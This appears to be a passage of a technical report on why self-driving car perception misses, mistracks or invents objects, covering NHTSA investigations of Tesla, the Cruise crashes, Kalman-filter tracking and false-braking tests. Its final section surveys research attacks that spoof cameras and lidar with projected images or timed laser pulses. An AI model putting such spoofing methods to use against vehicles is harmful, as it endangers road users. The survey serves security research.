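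The closing summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". A driver who gets no warning has no particular reason to look for the car that the system has missed. NHTSA does not say how many of these lead vehicles FSD detected and then lost, so we cannot tell from the summary whether tracking or detection failed more often.

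Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla also claimed that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

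The nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a crash rate either. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a rate would also require knowing the distance driven on FSD in fog or glare.

On the day it closed PE24031, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the more detailed second stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and includes newer model years. In its opening summary, NHTSA raised doubts about the updated detector as well as the original and listed six more recent incidents for review.

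NHTSA then sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, dated 2 July 2026. Several concern the causes of missed objects described above. NHTSA asks for the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the degradation detector's training data, what threshold the detector uses, and how often it is right and wrong. It also asks whether changes that Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real hazards, as raising a detection threshold does.

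Other requests concern what drivers knew. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" is accurate. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but NHTSA's letter does not describe the document's contents.

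Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends still listed EA26002 as an engineering analysis, with no recall. So NHTSA has raised a serious concern about the degradation detector but has not formally found a defect.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

A system can also lose track of a person it has already detected at close range. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her too, then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) before it stopped, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission. She was seriously injured but survived.

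Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the accident. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the Cruise car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the Nissan hit her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three later failures: the car failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of its body had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Together, these errors led the car to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop.

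The first failure is a missed object, and two of the causes already described may have contributed. A person lying against or under a car is largely hidden from its sensors, and very few training images show one. Even without better detection, the car could have avoided the dragging. It had registered a collision and could have stayed where it was until someone checked what it had hit. Cruise recalled its software the following month to change how its cars respond after a collision.

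Outside experts can only partly check Exponent's account. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from the published reports, notes that Exponent's 86-page analysis is public only in redacted form.

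## Why do tracks jitter, break and swap identities?

A track can break even when the detector never misses the object. In one test from *A2RL Vmax* (2026), a dataset from driverless car racing, a common tracker received error-free detections. It followed the other cars most of the time but broke many tracks and switched identities in fast corners, probably because its motion filter could not keep up with such quick changes in motion. Ordinary traffic turns more gently, but road trackers often use the same kind of filter, and the detections they receive also flicker and shift.

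### One cycle of a tracker

For every frame, the tracker predicts, matches and updates its tracks, starts new ones and deletes old ones, as described in the first section. If a cyclist was last detected 20 metres ahead, riding away at 4 metres per second, the tracker predicts a distance of 20.4 metres for a frame a tenth of a second later.

The tracker gives each pairing of a track with a detection a mismatch score, such as the distance between the predicted and detected positions. It rules out pairs beyond a set limit, called the gate, and then usually picks the combination with the lowest total score. Each leftover detection starts a tentative track. Many trackers report this track only after two or three matches, which keeps out one-frame phantoms but equally delays the first report of a real pedestrian.

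A gate width that prevents one error can cause another. A new track has no velocity yet, so the tracker first predicts that the object will stay put. A car travelling at 30 metres per second will be three metres away a tenth of a second later, outside a two-metre gate, and its track will break. For the racing cars, the researchers widened the gate from two metres to eight to reduce identity switches. On a busy pavement, an eight-metre gate would take in a dozen people, and the tracker could match a track to the wrong one.

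### The Kalman filter in one dimension

The update step usually relies on a Kalman filter. Take a car ahead on a straight road. Its track holds a position p and a velocity v along the road, after the software has subtracted the self-driving car's own movement. If Δt is the time between frames, the prediction is

p⁻ = p + v·Δt  and  v⁻ = v

The filter also keeps a running estimate of its own errors. Let P be the variance of the predicted position. It grows with every prediction, because the car may have sped up or slowed down since the last frame. Let R be the variance of the detector's position noise. The gain is then

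K = P ÷ (P + R)

and when a detection arrives at position z, the filter computes

p = p⁻ + K·(z − p⁻)

v = v⁻ + K_v·(z − p⁻)

K is the weight on the new measurement. The filter's position estimate equals the measurement at K = 1 and the prediction at K = 0. The velocity gain K_v equals C ÷ (P + R), where C is the covariance between the errors in predicted position and velocity. A detection further ahead than predicted suggests that the car is also moving faster than predicted.

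Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 0.17 metres and the detection has one of 0.2 metres. Then K = 0.029 ÷ (0.029 + 0.040) = 0.42. If a parked car's track is at 20 metres and the next detection is at 20.2 metres, the filter moves the track to 20.08 metres. With a velocity gain of 1.14 per second, it also estimates that the parked car is moving at 0.23 metres per second.

### A smooth speed or a prompt one

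That false speed is small compared with what the raw detections would give. Without a filter, the simplest way to estimate speed is to subtract one position from the next and divide by the time between them. If each position has an independent error of 0.2 metres, the variances add, and the typical error of the difference is

√(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 metres

If noise shifts a car's measured position by about 28 centimetres between frames a tenth of a second apart, the calculated speed is wrong by about 2.8 metres per second, a jogging pace. A parked car would seem to lurch forward and back several times a second. A faster sensor makes this worse because the same position noise is divided by a shorter time, giving an error of 5.7 metres per second at 20 frames per second.

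A lower gain spreads each correction over more frames, which averages away much of the noise but also smooths out real changes. The table compares the two effects for the noise above, at 10 frames per second. In the last column, a car that was driving at 20 metres per second (45 mph) has braked at 6 metres per second squared for one second, so its true speed is 14 metres per second.

| Method | Typical false speed of a parked car (m/s) | Reported speed of the braking car (m/s) |
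| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between two frames | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| Filter with K = 0.42 | 0.29 | 16.0 |
| Filter with K = 0.20 | 0.07 | 18.5 |

The last filter makes the parked car appear stationary, but after one second it has registered only a quarter of the speed the braking car has lost. It also places that car 1.2 metres too far ahead. A planner that relies on this track starts slowing down late and then has to brake harder.

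Engineers choose between these rows mainly by setting how much acceleration the filter allows for. The two filters in the table allow for random accelerations of about 3 and 0.5 metres per second squared. Such settings usually need careful tuning by hand, as *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) points out. No setting gives both the lowest noise and the shortest delay, because a single displaced detection looks the same whether it comes from noise or from a driver who has just braked.

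### Errors that last too long to average out

The calculation above assumes that each frame's error is independent of the previous frame's. But many position errors persist or drift for a second or more, and the filter follows them as if the object had moved.

A track can drift as more of an object comes into view. When a car approaches a parked van from behind, its sensors may detect only the rear doors, and the detector estimates a box three metres long. Over the next second, the van's side comes into view and the box grows to its true length of five metres. The rear edge stays in place, but the centre shifts forward by a metre. A tracker that follows centres will calculate that the van is pulling away at up to 1 metre per second, and the prediction software may predict that it will move out into the lane.

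Some driver-assistance systems estimate the time to a collision from how fast an object's image grows in the camera, so changes in box size can directly affect the estimate. If a car ahead is 100 pixels wide and its image grows by 1 pixel per frame at 10 frames per second, the time to collision is 100 ÷ 10 = 10 seconds. If jitter adds one pixel to the growth per frame, the estimate drops to 5 seconds, and if it removes one, the cars no longer seem to be approaching each other. Zhang and Wang (2016) raised this problem in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* and noted that a detector can be consistently wrong and still stable. For example, a box that always cuts off a pedestrian's feet has a constant offset, which cancels out when the software subtracts the box's position in one frame from its position in the next.

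A tracked car's heading can also be unstable. The front and rear of a distant car look much alike in lidar data, so a detector may turn the box by 180 degrees from one frame to the next. The turned box covers the same ground and still has an IoU of 1, but the prediction software then receives a car facing the wrong way down the lane, and the planner may brake for oncoming traffic. If the tracker averages the two headings, the result can point sideways across the road. Even a 5-degree heading error, for a car moving at 20 metres per second, implies a sideways speed of 1.7 metres per second, enough to cross a whole lane in about two seconds. Wang and colleagues show a recorded example in which a box that shook slightly in position and heading led to a forecast that a stationary car would merge into traffic. In another of their examples, a flickering box led to a wrong match, which led to an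 abnormal velocity.

Sensors can also place the same object in different positions. If a camera frame is 50 milliseconds older than the lidar sweep it is combined with, an object approaching at 20 metres per second appears a metre apart in the two. A camera mounted half a degree out of line misplaces an object 50 metres away by 44 centimetres. When the better detection comes from the lidar in one frame and the camera in the next, the object's tracked position jumps back and forth, and a jump of one metre in a tenth of a second looks like movement at 10 metres per second. *FlowAD* (2026) reports that its planner withstood faults of this kind better than an earlier planner, SparseDrive. The test altered the camera calibration and the car's estimate of its own position by up to 5 per cent, and sometimes supplied frames up to two steps old.

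### Crossing paths and deleted tracks

In a crowd, position noise can also cause the tracker to match detections to the wrong tracks. Suppose two pedestrians walking in opposite directions are side by side, half a metre apart, and each detection has a typical error of 0.2 metres along the line between them. In about 4 per cent of frames, the errors make them appear to have changed places. If the tracker matches by position alone, it may then swap their tracks. Each pedestrian is now assigned the other's velocity, so someone who has just stepped off the road is forecast to walk back into it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends watching recordings of crossings and occlusions as well as computing tracking scores.

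Some experimental systems let a car combine its own tracks with those from other vehicles or roadside sensors, but the extra viewpoints do not necessarily help. According to *V2X-RECT* (2025), position errors between the views can cause one track to be matched to several others, so that system checks how well the matched tracks overlap before it predicts motion.

While an object is occluded, the tracker has no detections to match to its track. In the previous section's example, a van hid a pedestrian for 3.6 seconds. A tracker that deletes tracks after three frames without a detection will open a new one when the pedestrian reappears, with no record of where they came from. In the new track's first frames, the prediction software cannot tell whether the pedestrian is standing or walking towards the road. Uber's software had a similar effect in Tempe each time the pedestrian's class changed.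 A tracker that keeps the track for four seconds preserves the pedestrian's history, but if the pedestrian stops behind the van, the track will keep moving and emerge on the far side, where there is no one.

In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) showed how delays in detection can break tracks and stop a car. They ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator, where the car had to drive 60 metres and change lanes. It first did this in 30 seconds. When the researchers added four vehicles in the neighbouring lane, the lidar detector had more work to do, and the share of frames that took over 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8 to 23 per cent. A real-time system drops such frames. The detector was as accurate as before, but some vehicles went unreported for more than a second, so the tracker deleted them. They reappeared as new objects with no past positions, which led to poor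 forecasts. When the next detections contradicted the forecasts, the planner had to start again, and this happened so often that the car stopped and never changed lanes.

The same researchers found a much smaller effect in recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset. When they slowed the detector and removed the frames it would have dropped, the average forecast position shifted by at most 0.24 metres and the final position by at most 0.34 metres. The system never lost more than two frames in a row in these recordings, so the length of a gap seems to matter more than the total number of dropped frames. However, the paper describes only one stopped car in detail and gives no rate for such failures.

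*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) identifies another problem that broken tracks cause, in software that searches recorded drives for particular manoeuvres. If a car's track number changes while it is overtaking, for example, the software treats it as two cars that each did half the manoeuvre, and may not find the event. Engineers who use such searches to collect test cases could therefore miss some of the scenes in which their tracker did worst.

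### The Cruise bus and the Waymo tow truck

On 23 March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus, which had two sections connected by a flexible joint, had pulled out from a stop ahead of the car. The car detected both sections at first, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one from the car's sensors. Shortly afterwards the bus slowed. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software wrongly determined that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

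Cruise describes all of this as a prediction error, but the filing describes two separate mistakes, one in tracking and one in prediction. The tracking mistake was a wrong estimate of the hidden front section's position and speed. As with the pedestrian behind the van, no new detection could correct it. The prediction mistake was to assume that the rear section would follow the front one, which is normally a sound assumption for a bus. Together they caused a crash because this assumption let an outdated estimate override a current measurement. The rear section was in plain view and slowing down, but the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front section, as Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* confirms.

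A software release on 12 January 2023 introduced the fault, and Cruise corrected it on all 300 affected driving systems two days after the crash. The company called the combination of circumstances exceptionally rare. The bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds of the bus's front section disappearing from the car's view, and Cruise found no other such collision in over a million driverless miles. This evidence comes from Cruise's own records and simulations.

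The Waymo recall over towed vehicles concerns two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared centre turn lane. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned, so it hung out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty, the speed differences were low and nobody was injured. Waymo updated its software between 20 December and 12 January and later recalled the old version, which had been on 444 vehicles.

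As far as Waymo has disclosed, only prediction failed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) mentions no missed object or broken track, only an incorrect forecast of the pickup's motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Waymo left the cause field blank in this filing too, so we do not know which assumption was wrong. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line behind the tow truck, or that it would travel in the direction it was pointing. A smoother track would probably not have helped in either case, because the pickup really was at an angle and stayed there. Two Waymo cars also made the same mistake minutes apart, which random jitter would be unlikely to cause.

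### How far tracking errors spread

Researchers usually train and test motion prediction on tracks that people have cleaned up. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, warns that results can be much worse once the tracks come from a real perception system. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, measured this for pedestrians in surveillance video. They trained prediction networks in several ways and tested them on the output of a real tracker. Each network made 20 guesses at a pedestrian's future path, and the researchers scored the best one by its average distance from the true path. These are the results for one network, MART, on two sets of footage, one from a town centre in Oxford and one called VIRAT:

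| Training data | Tracks smoothed before the test? | Oxford (m) | VIRAT (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean tracks | no | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| Clean tracks | yes, by a Kalman filter | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Output of the same tracker | no | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clean tracks with artificial tracking errors | no | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Smoothing the tracks recovered some of the accuracy, but training on imperfect tracks recovered more. The artificial errors worked best when they drifted over several frames, as a Kalman filter's errors tend to, rather than being independent in each frame.

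Smoothing also made MART's forecasts on the Oxford footage more overconfident, although they were closer on average. Each forecast came with a region that should contain the pedestrian's true position 95 per cent of the time. MART's regions did so 83 per cent of the time with unsmoothed tracks, but only 75 per cent with smoothed ones. Another network, VISTA, improved with smoothing, though only from 26 to 46 per cent. A planner that relied on such regions would leave too little room around pedestrians. However, the study did not include a planner, and its cameras were fixed in place, so the tracker did not have to deal with errors in a car's own position.

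*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) examined how much the planner contributes to collisions. It used UniAD, a research system that tracks objects, forecasts their motion and then plans with a learned network. In a simulator that renders camera images from recorded drives and inserts extra cars, Look kept UniAD's perception and forecasts but replaced its planner with sixteen hand-written ones. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. The best replacement completed the route in 31 of these runs (17 per cent).

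Look concludes that the planner, not the perception, caused those 31 crashes. That is plausible, since the replacement had only UniAD's error-prone output to work with. But although both planners used the same perception network, they didn't necessarily receive the same list of objects. Once the replacement steered differently, the cameras recorded different views, some of which may have been easier to interpret. The result also doesn't mean that perception caused the other 151 crashes. The replacement planner has its own weaknesses, and it brought no improvement in the scenarios where the inserted car steers straight at the self-driving one.

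## Why do cars detect and brake for things that are not there?

A phantom detection starts with something that resembles an object in the sensor data, such as a shadow or a cloud of steam. If its confidence score stays above the detector's threshold for two or three frames in a row, the car may brake as it would for a real road user.

### Physical causes, sensor by sensor

A camera records brightness and colour, but it does not measure height. On a sunny day an overpass casts a dark band with sharp edges across the road, and in a single image that band can look like a low, dark object. Take a camera 1.4 metres above the road and a shadow that begins 50 metres ahead and ends at 65 metres. The shadow's far edge appears at the same height in the image as the top of an object that stands 50 metres away and is

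1.4 × (1 − 50 ÷ 65) ≈ 0.32 metres

tall, roughly a log lying across the lane. As the car approaches, the shadow's outline grows faster than the log's. But suppose the car is doing 65 mph and a one-metre object at 50 metres is 20 pixels tall in its camera. The two outlines then differ by a third of a pixel after one frame and by about 12 pixels after a full second. A network that uses only one or two frames has to judge by appearance.

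Reflections are harder to rule out by appearance, because a cyclist reflected in a shop window has the right shape and colour and even moves like a cyclist. The same is true of printed pictures. Detectors learn what people look like from photographs, so a photograph of a runner on a van door closely matches the training data. Its size does not give it away either, since a printed figure 90 centimetres tall at 10 metres covers as many pixels as a real person of 1.80 metres at 20 metres. (People can also project or print such images to fool a car on purpose.)

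Lidar would show that the van door is flat, but it also produces phantoms. It measures distance correctly only if each pulse travels in a straight line. Glass or a polished tanker can reflect the pulse onto a real object, and the echo comes back by the same route. If the glass is 15 metres away and the pulse travels another 5 metres to a cyclist, the lidar places the cyclist 20 metres away, behind the glass. Software could discard such points if it had the location of the glass, but clean glass often returns almost no echo. A car turning towards a glass-fronted building may detect its own reflection as an oncoming vehicle.

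Road signs cause a different problem, because their coating sends light straight back to its source. If a sign returns 1,000 times as much light as an ordinary surface, and 0.1 per cent of it leaks into each neighbouring beam, those beams record echoes as strong as those from an ordinary object. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, five false points on either side make a sign 50 metres away look about 1.7 metres wider, so a sign on the verge may seem to stick out into the lane.

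Exhaust on a cold morning, steam from a manhole and spray behind a truck all contain droplets that scatter a lidar's laser pulses. A dense cloud can return as many points as a car, from a place where a car could be. Many lidars record several echoes per pulse, and the last one usually comes from the solid surface behind the cloud. If the cloud is too dense for the pulse to get through, there is no echo from that surface.

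Radar passes through steam, but its poor vertical resolution makes it hard to distinguish bridges and sign gantries from obstacles on the road. If a radar is mounted half a metre above the road and its beam extends 5 degrees upwards, a gantry 5.5 metres high stays in the beam until the car is 57 metres away. Stopping from 65 mph with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared takes 60 metres, so a car that waits to see whether the object leaves the beam will be too close to stop if it is a stationary truck. Many radar-based systems have therefore ignored echoes from stationary objects unless a camera confirmed them, which makes these systems more likely to miss a stopped vehicle.

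Metal beside the road can cause phantoms too. A guardrail can reflect radar waves onto a truck and back, which makes a second truck appear on the far side of the rail. On a curve, the rail itself may be directly ahead of the car. If the curve has a radius of 300 metres and the rail runs four metres outside the car's path, a straight line forward from the car's nose meets the rail after 49 metres. The car will hit the rail only if it fails to turn, so the software must estimate the curve accurately to judge whether the rail is an obstacle.

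Drivers told US regulators that guardrails on curves and the shadows of overpasses had set off their automatic emergency brakes, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. One of them, Carrie Moore, said her truck braked fully beside a guardrail on a snowy Michigan highway in 2022. The truck jackknifed on the ice. Land Line's *AEB light vehicle rule approaches finish line* also reports her account. These explanations are the drivers' own, and a driver cannot see which sensor caused the braking.

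### What the network adds from context

When sensor data are ambiguous, a network may use location to decide whether an object is present, as well as how to label it. Suppose a person is three times as likely as a shadow to produce a certain faint upright shape. If people outnumber such shadows four to one on crosswalks in the training data, the odds that the shape is a person there are 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. If the shadows outnumber people 200 to 1 on freeways, the odds there are 3 to 200, a probability of 0.015. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the network would report a person on the crosswalk but not on the freeway. Using location this way prevents many phantoms on freeways but produces some on crosswalks, where a shadow may get a high score mainly because of where it is.

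Training labels can strengthen the effect. When a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, annotators often keep labeling the person with a box because they know from earlier frames that someone is there. A network that receives only the current frame then learns to output "pedestrian" for an image with no visible person. After enough such examples, it may report people behind parked vans when there are none. Some caution around parked vans is sensible, but a box with a position and a speed implies much more certainty than a warning that someone might be there.

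### One false alarm in a million frames

An error rate that looks excellent in a test can still be too high for the road. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system raises one false alarm per million frames. At 10 frames per second, a million frames last 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of driving. Someone who drives an hour a day would get about one false alarm a month. If 695,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, together they produce

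695,000 ÷ 27.8 ≈ 25,000

false alarms every day.

Real emergencies are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber justified ones. If a car needs to brake hard for a real obstacle once in 1,000 hours (another invented figure), it will raise 36 false alarms for every justified one. Uber delayed emergency braking by one second to try to cope with false alarms of this kind.

Raising the detection threshold removes phantoms, but it also removes real objects with low scores. In the following example, confidence scores average 0.7 for hard-to-detect pedestrians and 0.3 for misleading shadows. Each set of scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

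| Threshold | Pedestrians missed, per frame | Shadows reported, per frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.13% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.003% |

Only a detector that separates the two groups better, or evidence from another source, can lower both numbers at once.

Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each error is. If p is the probability that the object is real, braking has the lower expected cost when

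p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

where C_false is the cost of braking for nothing and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for something real. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the car should brake at any probability above about 0.1 per cent. But at that limit, 999 of every 1,000 stops would be for nothing, and each would carry some risk of a rear-end collision.

The choice of threshold also depends on whether the car has a driver. An attentive driver can brake for some objects the system misses, but can react to a phantom only after the car has begun to slow. This gives makers of driver-assistance systems a reason to favour a high threshold. A high threshold would be harder to justify in a driverless car, where no one can brake for the objects the system misses.

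### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla braking

In November 2021 the number of Tesla owners complaining to NHTSA about sudden braking began to rise. The agency had 99 complaints by the end of that year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened investigation PE22002. The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The complaints concerned braking under adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or FSD. NHTSA treated emergency braking, which comes with its own warnings, separately.

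NHTSA closed the case more than four years later. Its closing document, *ODI Resume* (2026), is dated 29 June, and the agency made the decision public on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA had received 1,182 reports and Tesla 25,731, for a total of 25,900 after the agency removed duplicates. The document also counts 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers, without specifying which reports this count covers. If it covers all of them, half a per cent of the cars produced an average of seven reports each. The braking may have clustered on certain cars or routes, or a few owners may have reported it often.

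At highway speed, the car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many of the complaints described fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the surface. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane.

NHTSA identified no collisions and cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" when it closed the case. A rough calculation shows why traffic behind could have avoided a collision in most of these events. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, about half of what Uber counted as an emergency. A car following one second behind at 65 mph is 29 metres back, and the gap shrinks to about 22 metres if its driver does nothing for those two seconds. A driver tailgating at 10 metres would have only about three metres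 left and would be closing at 15 mph.

NHTSA wrote that Tesla's data showed "some behavior that aligned with" the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This is consistent with reports of cars braking for shadows, because a shadow returns no radar echo and software that required both sensors to agree would have ignored it. But NHTSA does not give braking rates for cars with and without radar or name a technical cause, and Tesla may also have changed other software at the same time.

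The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the cars braked. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with publicity, including news reports and the opening of the investigation itself. Tesla released two software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first part of 2026. A fall this large suggests that the braking became rarer, although some owners may have stopped reporting it or sold their cars. The closing document does not address whether the updates made the cars miss more real objects. NHTSA has since asked Tesla about this, for fog and glare, in its separate investigation of FSD.

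A complaint about braking doesn't prove a phantom detection. If the software places a car on the 45 mph road that runs beside a 65 mph freeway, the car may slow by 20 mph even though it has detected every object correctly. Misreading a speed-limit sign would have the same effect. The planner may also slow the car because it predicts that a vehicle in the next lane will cut in. The complaints mention shadows, which suggests camera errors, and a drop in speed within one second is abrupt for a change of speed limit. Phantom detections therefore probably account for some of the cases, but the published evidence doesn't show how many.

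NHTSA states that closing the investigation is not a finding that no safety-related defect exists, and it reserves the right to act later.

False braking can be harmful, even though there were no crashes in the Tesla case. In 2024 NHTSA was investigating nearly 3 million Hondas over emergency braking with nothing ahead, and had 47 reports of crashes and 112 of injuries, according to an Associated Press report quoted by Land Line. Emergency braking is usually much harder than the drops in speed that Tesla owners described. NHTSA has also been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023. That investigation is based on only 18 complaints, but in some of them the truck stopped completely in its lane, Land Line reports.

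### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 involved Teslas that had stopped. At about 9.25 p.m. on 6 October, a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, when a truck clipped it and pushed it into a second truck. Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup ran into the back of another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died.

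The crashes drew attention only in late August 2026, when the news site Electrek matched them to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) says both filings list driver assistance as verified to be engaged and the car's speed as 0 mph. But Tesla blacked out the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information.

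It is therefore unknown why either car stopped. The cause could have been a phantom detection, a mechanical fault or a driver who pressed the brake. Some driver-assistance systems also stop the car when the driver no longer responds to warnings. The word "engaged" is also ambiguous, since TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes it as meaning engaged within 30 seconds of impact. The braking complaints in PE22002 do little to explain these stops, because they concerned newer cars that slowed without stopping.

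### Testing for false braking

The United States has adopted a rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks and limits false braking, but carmakers do not have to meet it yet. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* contains two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h (50 mph) in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, it drives between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart.

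The plate returns a strong radar echo, even though a car can safely drive over it. The gap between the stationary cars tests whether the system can measure accurately how far objects are to the side. Five seconds before the test car reaches the gap, it is 111 metres away, and each stationary car is only about 1.2 degrees off its path. Testers run both tests with and without the driver braking. The test car passes if its automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to any deceleration from the driver's braking.

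These tests can reveal a system that regularly mistakes steel plates or parked cars for obstacles, but they provide very little evidence about rare phantoms. A run lasts about five seconds, or 50 frames at 10 frames per second. If a system produces one false alarm per million frames, spread evenly over all driving, the chance of seeing one in a given run is 1 in 20,000. The test conditions also exclude several likely triggers. Testers must not run them under bridges or gantries, in rain or fog, or towards a low sun, and there can be no guardrail within 7.4 metres of the car's path.

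Carmakers argue that other parts of the rule will cause more false braking. The car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from up to 80 km/h without the driver's help. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs 31 metres to stop from that speed, four times as far as from 40 km/h, so the system has to decide to brake while the object is still small in the image. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) quotes a petition in which the industry's main trade group predicted more false positives and new rear-end collisions. The mechanism is plausible, but the prediction comes from companies that would have to pay for compliance. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The agency left the rule largely unchanged in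 November 2024, and the trade group sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

For most carmakers the deadline in the regulation is still 1 September 2029. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending it to September 2031 for major carmakers and September 2032 for small ones, because it says it is unsure whether carmakers can comply in time. NHTSA titled its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* clarifies that the notice is only a proposal. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary in a statement reproduced in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes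 A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* suggests that NHTSA might reconsider the mandate itself if carmakers can show that unexpected braking is a significant danger.

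## Can someone cause these errors on purpose?

A life-size picture of a runner on a van door can fool a detector by accident, and someone who wants cars to brake could put one there deliberately. Researchers have built attacks that cause phantom detections, missed objects, misclassifications and displaced tracks. Most of these attacks change what the car's cameras or lidar receive, without altering its software.

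### Phantoms from a projector or a laser

Nassi and colleagues (2020) projected pedestrians and road signs onto real surroundings to make driver-assistance systems mistake flat, short-lived images for solid objects. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a paper on fooling face recognition, attributes the weakness to sensing without depth. It also warns that sharper sensors can be easier to fool, presumably because they record a good fake in more detail. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes projecting false lane lines in front of a test vehicle and notes that such images exploit the network's intended function rather than a flaw in it.

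*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a road sign hidden in a printed advertisement, where a car's camera would detect it but passers-by would not notice it. *MobilBye* (2019) targeted Mobileye, a commercial driver-assistance system, with an attack that a drone can carry out, so the attacker does not have to be at the scene.

Lidar or radar can expose these phantoms by detecting a flat wall or an empty road where the camera detects a pedestrian. But a car that ignored objects only its camera detected would also ignore real pedestrians that the lidar missed. A car without lidar or radar has to detect over several frames that the image doesn't grow or move as a real object would, as with the shadows in the previous section.

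An attacker can also create phantoms in the lidar data by firing laser pulses at the sensor, timed to look like echoes from an object that isn't there. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested this on nine lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023). On one older model, they could place more than 6,000 false points in a chosen shape, such as a car or a person, compared with about 2,000 points from a real car just ahead.

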